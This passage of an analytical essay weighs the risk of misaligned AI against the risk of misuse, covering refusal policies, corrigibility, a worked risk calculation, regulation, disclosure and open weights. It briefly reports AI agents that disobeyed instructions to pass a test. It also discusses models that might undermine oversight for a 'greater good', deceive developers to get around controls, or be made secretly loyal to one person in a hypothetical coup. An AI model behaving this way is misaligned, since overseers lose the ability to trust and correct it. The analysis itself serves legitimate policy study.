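Developers could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how it wants Claude to behave, includes such a policy. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that, under this policy, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

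A system that can refuse its owner's orders for good reasons might also refuse them for bad ones, which reverses the trade-off. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter says a number of acquaintances prefer what the commenter calls OpenAI's strategy of making models obey orders. They worry that a model with long-term goals could decide to undermine human oversight for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions would have less reason to do so. That seems plausible, but obedience training is not a complete answer either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were told to use one specified method, and they disobeyed to pass a test.

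Safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. Corrigibility protects against contrary goals because people can change a goal that turns out badly, but it also lets anyone who gains control of the system give it a worse one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find a similar conflict over how independently a system acts. A less independent system is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but also less able to resist misuse.

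A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd does something much less dangerous than one who resists by locking up his officers and taking command. Similarly, an AI system that refuses to take part in a coup, but still lets people inspect it and switch it off, would deprive the plotters of some help without taking power from anyone. The plotters might retrain it, so this protection works only if someone else controls the retraining.

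Refusal also requires a judgement about what is legitimate. Suppose an earthquake strikes a week before an election, and the prime minister asks a government AI system to draft an order postponing the vote for a month. Refusing could keep people in the ruined towns from voting, but complying could help a prime minister who never means to hold the election. The company that develops the system decides in advance how it should weigh these risks. An article in Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to issue a "constitution", and notes that Anthropic's own research shows how little anyone can see of Claude's inner values. Until that improves, outsiders can't be sure that Claude would refuse when it mattered.

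### When alignment is worth the extra misuse

Alignment can be worthwhile even if it makes misuse more likely, provided it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI and a 3 per cent chance of one from misuse. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3 per cent, so the total risk is 12.7 per cent.

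Suppose that better alignment cuts the risk from misaligned AI to 2 per cent but doubles the risk from misuse to 6 per cent. The chance of avoiding both rises to 0.98 × 0.94, or 92.1 per cent, so the total risk falls to 7.9 per cent. The risk from misuse would have to reach about 10.9 per cent to cancel the gain.

The risks are probably not independent. A coup of this kind needs AI that mostly obeys, which makes the two catastrophes less likely to happen together, while a reckless race between companies makes both more likely. But the table shows that this dependence hardly changes the result. The severity of each catastrophe matters far more.

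| Assumption | Misuse risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| The risks are independent and equally bad | 10.9% |
| The two catastrophes never happen together | 11% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 10% |
| The risks are independent, but misuse is a tenth as bad | 84% |
| The risks are independent, but misuse is twice as bad | 6.9% |

(In the last two rows, if both catastrophes happen, only the worse one counts.)

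Someone who thinks a human dictator would preserve much of what people value should therefore accept a large increase in misuse risk for better alignment. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that one person ruling the world could be worse than an AI takeover. If it were twice as bad, the 6 per cent in the example would already be close to the most misuse risk worth accepting.

The calculation also depends on how long each risk lasts. The risk from misaligned AI might be high when people first build very capable systems, then almost disappear once they learn to align them. The risk of misuse would continue for as long as such systems exist. Suppose the 3 and 6 per cent risks of misuse are totals over 30 years, or about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent a year. If those yearly rates never fell, and the 10 and 2 per cent risks from misalignment were one-off, the added risk of misuse would cancel the benefit of better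 alignment after about 85 years. People would have that long to find better ways of preventing misuse, but they would have to keep using them under every later government.

### Different remedies for different harms

The most useful remedies for as-designed harm change what the owner of a technology gains from it or is allowed to do with it. A $15 tax on dirty fuel would give the driver who saves $10 a year by burning it a reason to switch. Similarly, a company that is liable for the harm it does has a reason to look for it. Competition law can give users alternatives, and constitutional limits can stop any one person from controlling an army.

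The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, is one such remedy. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act for making Facebook and Instagram users either accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without it. The Commission found that Meta should have offered a less personalised service to people who refused. More research on alignment would not have helped those users, because Meta's software was doing what Meta wanted.

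With contrary-goal harm, the owner usually wants the problem fixed too, but may not know about it or how to fix it. The remedies are alignment research, tests for unwanted goals, and containment, such as keeping an agent off the internet. A pause in development can give people time to do these things. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce any large-scale risks they find. An accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, includes loss of control among those risks.

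A remedy for one kind of harm may do nothing about the other. Light cigarettes did well in laboratory tests but still harmed smokers, and a pause in AI development would leave every existing social media feed running. Taxes and fines can't show engineers why an AI agent misbehaves, though they can give a company a reason to pay for the research. Liability is least useful for the largest catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

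### Measures that help with both

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social and legal measures reduce both risks more often than technical ones do. Their examples include outside assessments before release, clear rules on liability, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. *AI-enabled coups* reaches a similar conclusion. Monitoring AI systems for suspicious behaviour, for example, could reveal either an agent pursuing its own goal or one secretly serving someone else.

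Audits help prevent both kinds of harm only if the auditor is independent of the people who run the company. A model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive is well aligned if alignment means doing what the chief executive wants. An auditor who checked only whether the model did what the company's leaders wanted would pass it.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and thefts of model weights that lead to death or injury. The law therefore covers both contrary goals and misuse, but only where the harm or danger is severe, so it would not cover a feed that keeps a teenager awake until 2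 a.m.

Companies disclose much less when they can choose what to mention. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15 per cent the risk of misalignment. Almost no company in the sample acknowledged that AI could concentrate power among those who control it, although experts rated this among the most severe risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, and a company can manage a risk without mentioning it. Even so, investors who relied on these documents would learn little about the risks of misalignment or concentrated power.

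Compulsory disclosure can change behaviour as well as inform people. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. AI risks are harder to measure than emissions, so a similar rule for AI may achieve less.

### Measures that conflict

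The clearest conflict is over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. Publishing them spreads power and lets researchers without much money study how a model works. But it lets anyone remove the model's safeguards, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*The Alignment Trap* discusses whether keeping AI under human control could help a few people gain too much power. One participant answers that spreading power out would not prevent an AI takeover, since many AI systems could share power among themselves and leave people with none. So releasing AI systems openly is a reasonable protection against a monopoly, but a poor one against systems with goals of their own.

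The European AI Act reflects this conflict. It exempts developers of openly released models from some documentation requirements, unless the models are capable enough to pose large-scale risks. Developers of these more capable models can still let outside researchers study them under supervision, which preserves much of the benefit for safety research but does not spread power.

Ending the race between AI developers can also reduce one risk while increasing the other, depending on how governments do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect less racing to reduce both risks, and they are probably right if all the competitors slow down together. But a government might instead merge the competitors into one national project. Its staff would not have to skip safety tests to beat a domestic rival, but its director might control the only highly capable AI in the country. *AI-enabled coups* describes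 a hypothetical American project like this, set up in 2030, whose director makes its systems secretly loyal to himself and eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

Fear of a coup could also encourage one. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that leaders who believe in the danger may put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seizes power is on their side. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hope that leaders will agree to limits on everyone because none of them can be sure of winning, but that reason for agreeing weakens once one of them has a clear lead.
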